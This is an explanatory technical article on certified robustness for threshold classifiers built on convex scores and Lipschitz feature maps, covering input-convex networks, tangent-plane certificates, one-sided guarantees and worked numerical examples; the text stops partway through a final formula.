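# Certified robustness of threshold classifiers with convex scores and Lipschitz feature maps

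## Threshold classifiers, small perturbations and certificates

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a classifier assigns the same class to every input within a stated distance of a given one. Researchers want this guarantee because small deliberate changes to an image, an email or a program file can often change a trained model's output. A threshold classifier, one of the simplest kinds, computes one number from the input and outputs yes when that number exceeds a cut-off. Suppose the number is a convex function (roughly, one whose graph curves upward like a bowl) of features that change at a bounded rate with the input. A short formula then gives a distance within which no change to the input can turn a yes into a no. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) proposed classifiers of this type in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* and named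 them feature-convex.

### Scores, thresholds and margins

The email filter SpamAssassin is a threshold classifier. It runs a list of tests on each message, adds up the points of the tests that match, and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a cut-off, as Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains. Some tests have negative points, which lower the total. The default cut-off is 5. Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail SpamAssassin Conf* calls this "quite aggressive" and suggests 8 or 10 for an internet provider.

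In general the input x is a list of numbers. A feature map φ transforms it into features φ(x), and a function g turns the features into a single real number g(φ(x)), the score. Adding a constant τ, the threshold shift, gives the margin:

m(x) = g(φ(x)) + τ

The classifier assigns x to class 1 when m(x) is positive and to class 2 otherwise. In SpamAssassin, the features are ones and zeros that record which tests matched, g is a weighted sum of them, τ is −5, and class 1 is spam. Unlike the classifier defined here, SpamAssassin assigns ties to class 1, so a message with exactly 5 points counts as spam. The decision boundary is the surface that separates the two classes, and the margin is zero on it if the score is continuous.

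### Measuring a change

A perturbation δ changes an input x to x + δ. Deciding whether δ is small requires a norm, which measures its length. Three norms are standard. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For δ = (1, −2, 2), these norms are 5, 3 and 2.

The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker can make. An ℓ∞ limit lets every entry change by the full amount at once, while an ℓ1 limit is a total that the attacker must divide among the entries. The ℓ2 norm lies between these two. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates its scale with images whose pixels run from 0 to 255. With an ℓ2 limit of 1.0, where 1.0 is the full range of one pixel, an attacker can change one pixel by 255, ten pixels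 by 80 each, or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

The Lipschitz constant of a map is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a real-valued function h, it is the smallest L such that |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′. The function t² has no such constant because its slope grows without limit. The ReLU function max(0, t), the most common nonlinear step in neural networks, has constant 1. Some earlier work also reported a constant of 1 for the S-shaped sigmoid function, but Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that it is 1/4. Using 1 still gives a valid guarantee, but if the guarantee divides by the constant, it is four times smaller than necessary.

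For a linear function w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, the Lipschitz constant is the dual norm of the weight vector w. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) gives the usual definition, which amounts to

‖w‖\* = the largest value of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

The dual norm of the weight vector is the most that a linear function can rise when the input moves one unit. If the input distance is ℓ1, the dual norm is ℓ∞, because the function rises most when the entry with the largest absolute weight moves the whole unit. If the distance is ℓ∞, the dual norm is ℓ1, because every entry can move one unit and every weight contributes. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

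Last, convexity. A function is convex when the straight segment between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. At every point z, a convex function g that is finite everywhere has at least one plane that touches the graph there and lies nowhere above it. The slope s of such a plane is a subgradient, and it satisfies

g(z′) ≥ g(z) + s·(z′ − z) for every z′.

Where g is smooth, its only subgradient is the gradient, but at a corner it has many. For example, every slope from −1 to 1 is a subgradient of |t| at t = 0.

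### Robust, certified and correct

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) distinguish robustness from certifiability in *Lipschitz Thinking*. A classifier is robust at x, for a given distance, if it gives every input within that distance of x the same answer as x. It is certifiable if a program can compute such a distance from the model itself. Neither property implies the other. A network may be robust to every change below some size even though nobody has a way to prove it. A linear classifier can always be certified, but the guaranteed distances are tiny if its inputs lie close to the boundary.

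A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because a stronger attack may succeed. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) lists defences that withstood the attacks of their day but failed against stronger ones. The paper's own network classified MNIST handwritten digits with 4.2% error, and its certificate proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most a tenth of its range could raise the error above 35%. Some of the gap between 4.2% and 35% may be real weakness and some may be slack in the proof, but the certificate alone does not show how much comes from each.

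Two distances keep these matters separate. The exact radius R(x) is the true distance from x to the nearest input of the other class:

R(x) = the infimum of ‖δ‖ over all δ for which x + δ gets the other answer.

A certified radius r(x) is a computed number such that no perturbation with ‖δ‖ < r(x) changes the predicted class. It cannot exceed R(x), because by the definition of R(x) some perturbation shorter than r(x) would then change the class. Zero is always a valid certified radius, but a useless one. A certificate is tight at x when r(x) = R(x), though some authors use "tight" for the largest radius that can be guaranteed from limited information about a model. Researchers usually evaluate a whole model by its certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and have a certified radius of at least r.

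A certificate does not show that an answer is right. If a filter takes a scam for an ordinary message, a certificate can only show that it would make the same mistake on all messages within the certified distance. A model can also be right about the original input but wrong about a nearby one, because the correct answer changes within that distance. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined an MNIST model that was both correct and certified to ℓ∞ radius 0.4 on 87% of test images. They altered digits within that radius, trying to make people read them as other digits. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand. The certificates were valid, but the radius was large enough to turn one digit into another. A larger certified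 radius is therefore an improvement only up to the distance at which the correct answer changes.

### One class to protect

Much of the research on certificates seeks a guarantee for every class, but many attackers want to escape only one. A spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate mail and gains nothing when a legitimate message lands in the spam folder. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described the same pattern in fraud detection, intrusion detection and counter-terrorism, where the adversary manipulates data to make the classifier produce false negatives. Pfrommer and colleagues add malware, hate speech and insurance claims, and formalize the problem. Class 1 is the sensitive class, the one an attacker wants to escape. For an input x with m(x) > 0, the task is to find a radius within which the margin stays positive, while inputs in class 2 get no guarantee.

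A one-sided certificate gives no protection against attacks in the opposite direction, such as an attempt to get a rival's legitimate mail blocked. It is easier to prove, though, because the proof needs only a lower bound on the margin near x.

### The linear classifier in full

Let the score be w·x + b with w nonzero, so that m(x) = w·x + b + τ, and take an input with m(x) > 0. Its exact radius is

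R(x) = m(x) / ‖w‖\*.

The proof has two halves. The first shows that no shorter perturbation works, and it rests on Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖\*‖δ‖. For ℓ1 distance the inequality holds because replacing every |wᵢ| by the largest one can only increase the sum of the terms |wᵢ||δᵢ|. For ℓ∞ distance, replace every |δᵢ| by the largest one instead. For ℓ2 it is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A perturbation δ changes the margin by exactly w·δ, so

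m(x + δ) = m(x) + w·δ ≥ m(x) − ‖w‖\*‖δ‖,

and the right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < m(x)/‖w‖\*. The answer therefore stays class 1.

The second half constructs a perturbation of exactly that length that succeeds. The definition of the dual norm gives a direction u of length 1 with w·u = ‖w‖\*. The perturbation δ = −(m(x)/‖w‖\*)u lowers the margin from m(x) to zero, which counts as class 2.

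With w = (3, 4) and a margin of 10, the numbers are as follows.

| Distance | Dual norm of w | Exact radius | Perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 | (0, −2.5) |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 10/5 = 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (−10/7, −10/7) |

Each perturbation in the last column lowers 3x₁ + 4x₂ by exactly 10. The ℓ1 attacker changes only x₂, which has the larger weight. The ℓ2 attacker moves x directly against w, and the ℓ∞ attacker changes both entries by the same amount, each against the sign of its weight. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general rule for ℓp distance, which it credits to Melachrinoudis. Entry i moves against the sign of wᵢ by an amount proportional to |wᵢ|^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The geometry predates the security problem, as Mangasarian (1997) used a closed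 form for the nearest point on a plane, in any norm, to fit planes between two sets of points in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*.

The formula also shows why a margin by itself doesn't measure robustness. Multiplying w, b and τ by ten makes every margin ten times larger but leaves the boundary and all the radii unchanged. The three radii can also differ greatly when there are many inputs. If 10,000 inputs each have weight 1 and the margin is 10, the ℓ1 radius is 10, the ℓ2 radius is 0.1 and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.001. Changing every entry by a thousandth, far too little to notice in an image, is then enough to flip the answer.

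For a linear classifier, the same distance formula also holds for class 2, with |m(x)| in place of m(x). For a convex score, only the lower-bound part of the argument still holds, with a subgradient in place of w, so it certifies only inputs in class 1.

### Other routes to a certificate

Three families of methods dominate outside the linear case. Global Lipschitz bounds divide the margin by one constant that limits the score's rate of change everywhere. They take little compute but, as Luo and colleagues note, are typically loose. Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a majority vote over copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added. It certifies an ℓ2 radius that grows with the size of the majority and holds with high probability, but it usually needs thousands of evaluations per input. Verification by optimization writes the network and the permitted perturbations as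 a system of constraints. A solver then looks for a perturbation that changes the answer, or proves that none exists.

A verifier is complete if it always settles the question. Complete verification of ReLU networks can take a lot of computation in the worst case. Each ReLU unit either passes its input through or outputs zero, so n units can leave a solver with 2ⁿ separate linear problems, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex*. They argued that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed solution is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in the original proof, repaired them, and showed that the problem remains NP-complete with a single layer. Strictly, the NP-complete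 problem is deciding whether an input that violates the property exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classes the complementary problem, proving that no such input exists, as coNP-complete.

Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, shows that robustness is decidable in polynomial time for purely linear networks, which have no ReLU units, under ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distance. A convex score built from ReLU units may have as many linear pieces as any other network, but the plane given by a subgradient at one input never lies above the score, so it gives a lower bound on the margin without a search through the pieces.

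## A convex score and its one-sided guarantee

Let the feature map φ be the identity. The score is then g(x), a convex function of the raw input, and the margin is m(x) = g(x) + τ. For an input in class 1, the margin and the slope of g at that one input are enough to compute a certified radius.

### The tangent-plane certificate

Take an input x with m(x) > 0 and a subgradient s of g at x. Adding τ to both sides of the subgradient inequality gives, for every perturbation δ,

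m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) + s·δ.

Hölder's inequality limits how far the right-hand side can fall, since s·δ is never below −‖s‖\*‖δ‖. Therefore

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − ‖s‖\*‖δ‖,

and the margin stays positive whenever ‖δ‖ is less than

r(x) = m(x) / ‖s‖\*.

Where g is smooth, s is the gradient and the radius is m(x)/‖∇g(x)‖\*. Pfrommer and colleagues prove a more general form whose denominator also includes the Lipschitz constant of the feature map.

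The expression m(x) + s·δ is the margin of a linear classifier, and r(x) is that classifier's exact radius. The convex classifier's margin is never lower than this linear margin, so every input that the convex classifier assigns to class 2 is also in class 2 for the linear one. The convex classifier's boundary is therefore at least as far from x as the linear classifier's.

The formula fails only if s is zero. The first inequality then becomes m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) > 0 for every δ, so the classifier assigns all inputs to class 1 and the radius is infinite. A classifier that outputs class 2 for any input therefore has no zero subgradient at a class 1 input.

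Computing the certificate takes one forward pass through the model to get the margin and one backward pass to get the gradient. The same gradient works for every norm, because only the dual norm in the denominator changes. The proof assumes only that the model is convex, so it covers convex neural networks, convex quadratic functions and maxima of linear functions.

### Comparison with a global Lipschitz bound

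A global Lipschitz bound divides the margin by a constant at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere, even far from x. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) explains that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is one upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant.

Consider a single input x, with τ = 0 and

g(x) = max(x, 5x − 20).

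The slope is 1 up to x = 5 and 5 beyond it. At x = 2 the margin is 2 and the slope is 1, so the certified radius is 2. This radius is exact, because the margin reaches zero at x = 0. The global Lipschitz constant is 5, which certifies a radius of only 2/5 = 0.4. A bound based only on that constant must allow for the margin falling at rate 5 right next to x, even though the steep piece starts three units to the right and leads away from the boundary.

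A local Lipschitz constant around x would also certify 2 here, but it requires a bound on the slope throughout that neighbourhood. Convexity makes this bound unnecessary, because the slope of a convex function never decreases along a straight line. If the function falls as the input moves away from x, it therefore falls fastest at x.

For class 1 inputs, the tangent-plane radius is never smaller than the global Lipschitz radius. To see this, let L be the Lipschitz constant and u a direction of length 1 with s·u = ‖s‖\*. Then

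‖s‖\* = s·u ≤ g(x + u) − g(x) ≤ L.

The certificate can work even when the score has no global Lipschitz constant. For example, the slope of g(x) = x² is unbounded, but at x = 3 with τ = −1, the margin is 8 and the slope is 6, so the certified radius is 8/6 ≈ 1.33. The exact radius is 2.

At a corner of the graph, the radius depends on which subgradient is used. For max(x, 5x − 20) with τ = 0, the margin at x = 5 is 5, and every number from 1 to 5 is a subgradient, giving radii from 5 down to 1. All are valid, and the subgradient with the smallest dual norm gives the largest radius. Software usually returns only one subgradient, so the radius computed at a corner may be smaller than necessary.

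The global constant is also harder to compute than the slope at x. For a function made of linear pieces, the tangent-plane certificate needs only the slope of the piece that contains x. The global constant is the largest dual norm among the slopes of all the pieces, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. For input-convex ReLU networks with d inputs, they find the ℓ1 constant by solving 2d linear programs and the ℓ∞ constant by solving 2^d. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) treat the norms between these two, including ℓ2, in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*. Under a standard complexity assumption, they show that even with one hidden layer of n units, no exact method can be essentially faster than listing the possible slopes, whose number can grow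 like n^(d−1). Approximations take less computation.

### Why the guarantee stops at class 1

With the same g, τ = −6 and x = 4, the score is 4 and the margin is −2, so the input is in class 2. Putting |m(x)| into the formula gives a claimed distance of 2/1 = 2. But the margin reaches zero where 5x − 20 = 6, at x = 5.2, only 1.2 away. At x = 5.5, still within the claimed distance, the margin is 1.5 and the answer is class 1.

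A guarantee for class 2 requires an upper bound on the margin near x, and a tangent plane gives only a lower bound. For class 2, the quotient is an upper bound on the exact radius. If we move a distance t from x in a direction u of length 1 with s·u = ‖s‖\*, the margin is at least m(x) + t‖s‖\*, so it reaches zero by t = |m(x)|/‖s‖\*. An attacker can therefore use the quotient that certifies an input in class 1 to find how far to push an input in class 2, and the gradient to find the direction.

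A concave score would reverse the roles of the two classes. The argument works for both classes only if the score is both convex and concave, meaning linear plus a constant. This is why the distance formula held on both sides of a linear boundary. To protect the other class, a designer has to swap the labels and train a new model.

A global Lipschitz constant gives certificates for both classes. At x = 4, it certifies a radius of 2/5 = 0.4 for class 2, which is valid but only a third of the exact radius.

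### Checking class 2 at the corners

Certifying a class 1 input means showing that the smallest margin in a ball around it is positive. This is a matter of minimizing a convex function, which is generally tractable, and Das and colleagues note that minimizing an input-convex ReLU network takes polynomial time. For a class 2 input, the largest margin in the ball must be zero or less, and finding it means maximizing a convex function, which is hard in general.

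If the ball has flat faces, however, there is a simple rule: a convex function on such a shape reaches its maximum at a corner. *Solving DC programs with a polyhedral component* (2016) cites this as well known, and the proof is short. Every point y of the shape is a weighted average of its corners v₁, …, v_k, with nonnegative weights λ₁, …, λ_k that sum to 1. Convexity then gives

g(y) ≤ λ₁g(v₁) + … + λ_k g(v_k) ≤ the largest of the g(vᵢ).

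An ℓ1 ball in d dimensions has 2d corners (*High-Dimensional Statistics*, 2023). For a ball of radius r around x, these are the points reached by raising or lowering a single entry of x by r. Evaluating the margin at these corners is enough to determine whether the whole ball is in class 2. If all the corners are in class 2, so is the ball. Any corner in class 1 is a successful attack at distance r.

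The same idea gives the exact ℓ1 radius. Along a straight line from a class 2 input, the margin can become positive only once, because a convex function that has risen above zero cannot come back down. Bisection locates any crossing on each of the 2d lines, and the shortest distance to a crossing is the exact radius. In the example with x = 4, moving left never leaves class 2 and moving right crosses the boundary after 1.2, so the radius is 1.2.

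An ℓ∞ ball is a cube with 2^d corners. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, checking every corner would take about 10²³⁶ evaluations, compared with 1,568 for an ℓ1 check. No method is likely to avoid this growth for all convex scores. Das and colleagues cite a 1990 proof by Bodlaender and colleagues, which implies that maximizing ‖Gλ‖₁ for a given matrix G is NP-hard when each entry of λ can be anywhere between 0 and 1. These values of λ form an ℓ∞ ball. A convex network with one hidden layer can compute the objective, because it is a sum of absolute values and |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). Certifying class 2 in ℓ∞ distance is therefore at least as hard as this maximization.

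An ℓ2 ball has no corners to check, and the score's maximum over it may lie anywhere on its surface. The ℓ1 check can still give weaker certificates for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, because a perturbation's ℓ1 norm is at most √d times its ℓ2 norm and d times its ℓ∞ norm. An exact ℓ1 radius R therefore certifies radii of R/√d in ℓ2 and R/d in ℓ∞. For an MNIST image, with d = 784, these are R/28 and R/784.

### Building a convex network

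Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016) introduced the input-convex neural network, or ICNN, in *Input Convex Neural Networks*. They were not working on robustness. They wanted to make predictions by minimizing a network's output over some of its inputs, and convexity makes that minimization tractable. In the fully convex version with ReLU units, the layers compute

z₁ = ReLU(C₁x + b₁),

z_k = ReLU(A_k z_{k−1} + C_k x + b_k) for k = 2, …, K − 1,

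g(x) = A_K z_{K−1} + C_K x + b_K.

Every entry of the matrices A_k must be zero or positive. The matrices C_k and the constants b_k may have any sign. From the second layer on, the C_k are called passthrough connections because they carry the input directly to later layers.

*Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (Gagneux, Massias and colleagues, 2025) explains layer by layer why the output is convex. Before the first ReLU, each unit computes a linear function of the input plus a constant, which is convex whatever the signs of the weights.

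ReLU preserves convexity because it is convex and never decreases. If u is convex, its value midway between two inputs is at most the average of its values at those inputs. Applying ReLU to both sides keeps the inequality because ReLU never decreases. Since ReLU is also convex, the ReLU of the average is at most the average of the ReLU values. The same steps work for any other weighted average. Convexity alone would not be enough, since t² and x² − 1 are both convex but (x² − 1)² is not. It equals 0 at x = −1 and x = 1, but 1 at x = 0.

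The next layer takes a weighted sum of these convex functions, which is convex if the weights are nonnegative. A negative weight would turn a convex function into a concave one, as with −ReLU(x). The passthrough connections add only linear functions of x, so their weights can have any sign without breaking convexity.

An ordinary ReLU network doesn't need passthroughs, because it can carry x to a later layer as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The sign rule forbids that subtraction, so Amos and colleagues connected the input directly to the later layers. Sivaprasad, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *The Curious Case of Convex Neural Networks*, solved the same problem with a different activation, ELU, which is convex and nondecreasing but lets negative values through. Pfrommer and colleagues removed the passthroughs in their harder experiments and added the output of one hidden layer to that of a later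 one, which also preserves convexity. The network can also use convolutions with nonnegative filters, and it can use max pooling because the maximum of convex functions is convex.

The sign rule also makes the backward pass reliable at corners. When the input to a ReLU unit is exactly zero, software has to pick a slope c between 0 and 1. If v is a subgradient of u at x, then for every y

ReLU(u(y)) ≥ ReLU(u(x)) + c(u(y) − u(x)) ≥ ReLU(u(x)) + c v·(y − x),

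where the second step needs c ≥ 0. So cv is a subgradient, and nonnegative weights preserve this property through the later layers. An ordinary network offers no such assurance. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is equal to x and has slope 1 everywhere, but software that picks c = 0 returns a slope of 0 at x = 0.

Many classifiers pass the score through a sigmoid to get a probability and compare it with 0.5, but the certificate has to use the score before the sigmoid. The sigmoid is increasing, so the decisions stay the same, but it is not convex, so the guarantee can fail. For example, the score g(x) = x has an exact radius of 5 at x = 5. The sigmoid's value there exceeds 0.5 by 0.493 and its slope is 0.00665, so the formula would give a radius of about 74.

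The ICNN rules guarantee convexity, but some convex networks break them. With one hidden layer, Gagneux and colleagues show that an ICNN of the same size can represent every convex function that a ReLU network can. With two hidden layers this is no longer true. Writing a = ReLU(x₁) and b = ReLU(x₂), their counterexample is

ReLU(−a + b − 1) + ReLU(2a + b − 0.5).

The weight −1 on a violates the sign rule, but the function is still convex because it equals the maximum of 0, 2a + b − 0.5 and a + 2b − 1.5. No ICNN with the same number of layers and units per layer can represent it.

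The certificate would also be valid for this network, but someone would first have to prove that the network is convex. Froese and colleagues show that checking convexity is easy with one hidden layer and hard with two or more. Under a standard complexity assumption, the running time of any general test grows as a power of the network's size, with an exponent that rises with the number of inputs. For an ICNN, checking the signs of the weights is enough.

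### A worked network

A small ICNN shows the whole calculation. With τ = 0, let

g(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(2x₂ − 1) − 1.

The two hidden units have input weights (1, 0) and (0, 2), and both have output weight 1. Input weights can have any sign, and the sign rule allows output weights of 1. At x = (2, 1) the units output 2 and 1, so the margin is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and the input is in class 1. Both units are active, so the gradient is the sum of their input weights, (1, 2).

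| Distance | Dual norm of (1, 2) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | max(1, 2) = 2 | 2/2 = 1 |
| ℓ2 | √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.236 | 2/2.236 ≈ 0.894 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |

The ℓ1 radius is smaller than the exact one, because the second unit switches off before the margin reaches zero.

The gradient (1, 2) is the network's steepest, so the exact global Lipschitz constant gives the same three radii at this input. The product of the layers' constants gives a smaller radius in ℓ2 distance. The first layer can stretch a change by a factor of 2 and the output layer by √2, so the product is 2.83 and the certified radius is 0.707. At x = (4, 0), where the second unit is off, the margin is 3 and the gradient is (1, 0). The certificate gives a radius of 3 there in all three norms, while the exact global constant gives 1.5, 1.34 and 1.

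The input (0, 0.5) has margin −1 and belongs to class 2. The ℓ1 ball of radius 0.5 around it has corners (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (0, 0), with margins −0.5, −1, 0 and −1. None is positive, so the whole ball is in class 2. Raising x₂ above 1 makes the margin positive, so 0.5 is the exact ℓ1 radius. This ℓ1 radius certifies radii of 0.354 in ℓ2 and 0.25 in ℓ∞, where the exact radii are 0.447 and 0.333.

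### Several classes

Pfrommer and colleagues describe two ways to extend the certificate to classifiers with more than two classes, one of which is sensitive. In the simpler method, a convex score first separates the sensitive class from the others, and a second classifier of any kind then distinguishes among the others.

They tested a version of this on Malimg, a collection of malware files converted to images. The first stage treated all 24 malware families as the sensitive class and separated them from mock clean files. An ordinary network then identified the family. Overall accuracy was 96.5%. Within the certified radius, no change to a detected malware file can make the system classify it as clean, though a change might make the second stage identify the wrong family.

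The other method gives each class its own output and chooses the class with the highest. The output g₁ of the sensitive class is convex, and the outputs g₂, …, g_c of the others are concave, which a designer can arrange by negating convex networks. Subtracting a concave function from a convex one leaves a convex function, so each difference g₁ − gᵢ has its own tangent-plane certificate. The smallest of these is a certified radius for class 1:

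r(x) = the minimum over i ≥ 2 of (g₁(x) − gᵢ(x)) / ‖∇g₁(x) − ∇gᵢ(x)‖\*.

For example, take g₁(x) = max(x, 5x − 20), g₂(x) = 1 and g₃(x) = 2 − 2x. At x = 2, class 1 leads class 2 by 1, and their slopes differ by 1. It leads class 3 by 4, and their slopes differ by 3. Dividing each lead by its slope difference gives certificates of 1 and 1.33, so the certified radius is 1.

If all the outputs are convex, the argument fails, because the difference of two convex functions need not be convex. Let g₁(x) = x and g₂(x) = max(0, 5x − 20). At x = 3, g₁ exceeds g₂ by 3 and the difference has slope 1, so the formula gives a radius of 3. But the outputs are equal at x = 5, and g₂ is larger beyond it, so the exact radius is 2.

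Sivaprasad and colleagues trained image classifiers with one convex output per class, and used this freedom to advantage: with two such outputs, the regions of both classes can be nonconvex. The freedom is very large. Any function h with bounded second derivatives is a difference of two convex functions, since

h(x) = (h(x) + K‖x‖₂²) − K‖x‖₂²

and both terms are convex once K is large enough. Knowing that a margin has this form therefore says almost nothing about its shape.

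Pfrommer and colleagues conclude that all-convex outputs yield no tractable certificate. But a weak certificate exists if we know a Lipschitz constant L₂ for g₂. The tangent plane to g₁ at x limits how fast g₁ can fall, and L₂ limits how fast g₂ can rise, so (g₁(x) − g₂(x)) / (‖∇g₁(x)‖\* + L₂) is a valid radius for class 1. In the last example, this radius is 3/(1 + 5) = 0.5, a quarter of the exact radius.

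## Lipschitz feature maps and how they carry the guarantee back to the input

With the identity map, the inputs in class 2 always form a convex region, because a convex margin that is zero or less at two inputs is also zero or less on the whole segment between them. The classifier therefore cannot separate some sensitive classes from harmless inputs. Pfrommer and colleagues give the example of a sensitive class clustered around the origin, with harmless inputs in a ring around it. The segment between two opposite points of the ring, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), passes through the cluster, so a convex score that puts the ring in class 2 puts the centre there too. Swapping the labels would make the classes separable, but the certificate would then protect the harmless inputs.

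### Absolute values as features

Pfrommer and colleagues solve this with the feature map φ(x) = (x, |x|), where |x| is the list of absolute values of the entries of x. In two dimensions, it maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂, |x₁|, |x₂|). The harmless points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) become (1, 0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1, 0), whose midpoint is (0, 0, 1, 0). The origin maps to (0, 0, 0, 0), so it no longer lies between the harmless points, and a classifier with a convex score can put it in a different class.

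Write a for the first half of the features and b for the second half. One score that works is

g(a, b) = 1 − b₁ − b₂, with τ = 0.

Suppose the sensitive inputs lie within ℓ2 distance 0.5 of the origin and the harmless ones at distance 1 or more. For a sensitive input, |x₁| + |x₂| is at most 0.5√2 ≈ 0.71, so its margin is at least 0.29. For a harmless input, the sum is at least 1, so its margin is zero or less. Pfrommer and colleagues compare the map to the kernel trick in support vector machines, where added features let a flat boundary separate classes that it could not separate in the original space.

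The map doesn't separate every cluster from every ring. Within one quadrant the signs of x₁ and x₂ are fixed, so |x| is a linear function of x and the class 2 region is still convex there. Suppose the ring has radius 1 and a sensitive input lies at (0.6, 0.6), 0.85 from the origin. This input is the midpoint of (0.974, 0.226) and (0.226, 0.974), two points on the ring in the same quadrant, so its features are the midpoint of theirs. With any convex score of these features, if both ring points are in class 2, so is (0.6, 0.6). Using the distance from the origin, ‖x‖₂, as a feature would solve this case. It has Lipschitz constant 1 and separates any cluster from any ring that is farther out.

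### The certificate and its proof

Take an input x with m(x) > 0 and a nonzero subgradient s of g at the point φ(x). Let Lip(φ) be the Lipschitz constant of the feature map. With the threshold shift included, the theorem of Pfrommer and colleagues is that the answer stays class 1 for every perturbation shorter than

r(x) = m(x) / (Lip(φ) · ‖s‖\*).

With the identity map, Lip(φ) is 1 and the formula is the tangent-plane certificate.

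The proof chains three inequalities. The tangent-plane inequality for g, applied at φ(x) and φ(x + δ), gives

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) + s·(φ(x + δ) − φ(x)).

Hölder's inequality limits how far the last term can fall:

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − ‖s‖\* ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖.

The Lipschitz inequality then replaces the distance between the features with the distance between the inputs:

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − ‖s‖\* Lip(φ) ‖δ‖.

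The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < r(x).

The proof uses convexity only in the tangent-plane inequality, which requires g to be convex as a function of the features. The composite score g(φ(x)) need not be convex as a function of x. It would be if every feature were convex and g never decreased as a feature rose. But in the ring example, g falls as b rises, and the composite score 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| is a pyramid with its peak at the origin. A plane tangent to one face rises above the other faces, so it gives no lower bound. The proof still works because the same score is a plane in feature space, where the tangent-plane inequality holds.

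For this reason the slope in the formula must be the slope with respect to the features. Take a single input x with

g(a, b) = 1 + a − b,

so that the composite score is 1 + x − |x|. This equals 1 for every positive x and falls with slope 2 below zero. At x = 0.1 the margin is 1 and the slope with respect to x is 0, which would suggest an infinite radius. But the margin reaches zero at x = −0.5, so the exact radius is 0.6. The slope with respect to the features is (1, −1), and the theorem certifies 0.5. In software, the backward pass has to stop at the features instead of continuing to the input.

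Shrinking the features does not increase the certified radius. If we divide φ by 10 and adjust g to give the same scores, Lip(φ) becomes ten times smaller but ‖s‖\* becomes ten times larger, so the two changes cancel. A small Lipschitz constant is useful only if g can still separate the classes without steep slopes.

### The constants of (x, |x|)

For any two numbers, the absolute values differ by at most as much as the numbers themselves. When the input changes by δ, the first half of the features therefore changes by exactly δ, and each entry of the second half by at most |δᵢ|. This gives the Lipschitz constants for the three norms:

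- In ℓ1, the changes in the two halves add up, to at most 2‖δ‖₁, so the constant is 2.
- In ℓ2, their squares add up, to at most 2‖δ‖₂², so the constant is √2.
- In ℓ∞, only the largest change counts, and it is ‖δ‖∞, so the constant is 1.

Pfrommer and colleagues state these numbers as upper bounds, but they are exact. If no entry of x changes sign, both halves change by the same amounts, so the bounds hold with equality.

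For their classifier of cat and dog photographs, Pfrommer and colleagues used φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the dataset's average value for each colour channel. Subtracting μ does not change distances, so the Lipschitz constants stay the same, but the absolute values now bend at the average colour instead of at zero.

### A worked example and the choice of norm

In one dimension, let g(a, b) = 1 − b with τ = 0, so that the margin is 1 − |x|. At x = 0.5 the margin is 0.5, which equals the exact radius because the nearest input in class 2 is x = 1. The slope with respect to the features is (0, −1). The input is a single number, so all the norms agree on it, but there are two features, and we still have to choose a norm for them.

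| Norm on the features | Lipschitz constant of φ | Dual norm of (0, −1) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5/2 = 0.25 |
| ℓ2 | √2 | 1 | 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.5/1 = 0.5 |

All three radii are valid, but only the ℓ∞ radius is exact. In ℓ1 and ℓ2, the Lipschitz constant bounds the combined change in both features, although this score depends only on b.

The same freedom exists in higher dimensions. Luo and colleagues state their margin theorem with the same type of norm on a network's inputs and outputs, but the proof above does not require this. Hölder's inequality involves only the norm on the features, and the Lipschitz inequality can connect any two norms. The general radius is

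r(x) = m(x) / (L · ‖s‖\*),

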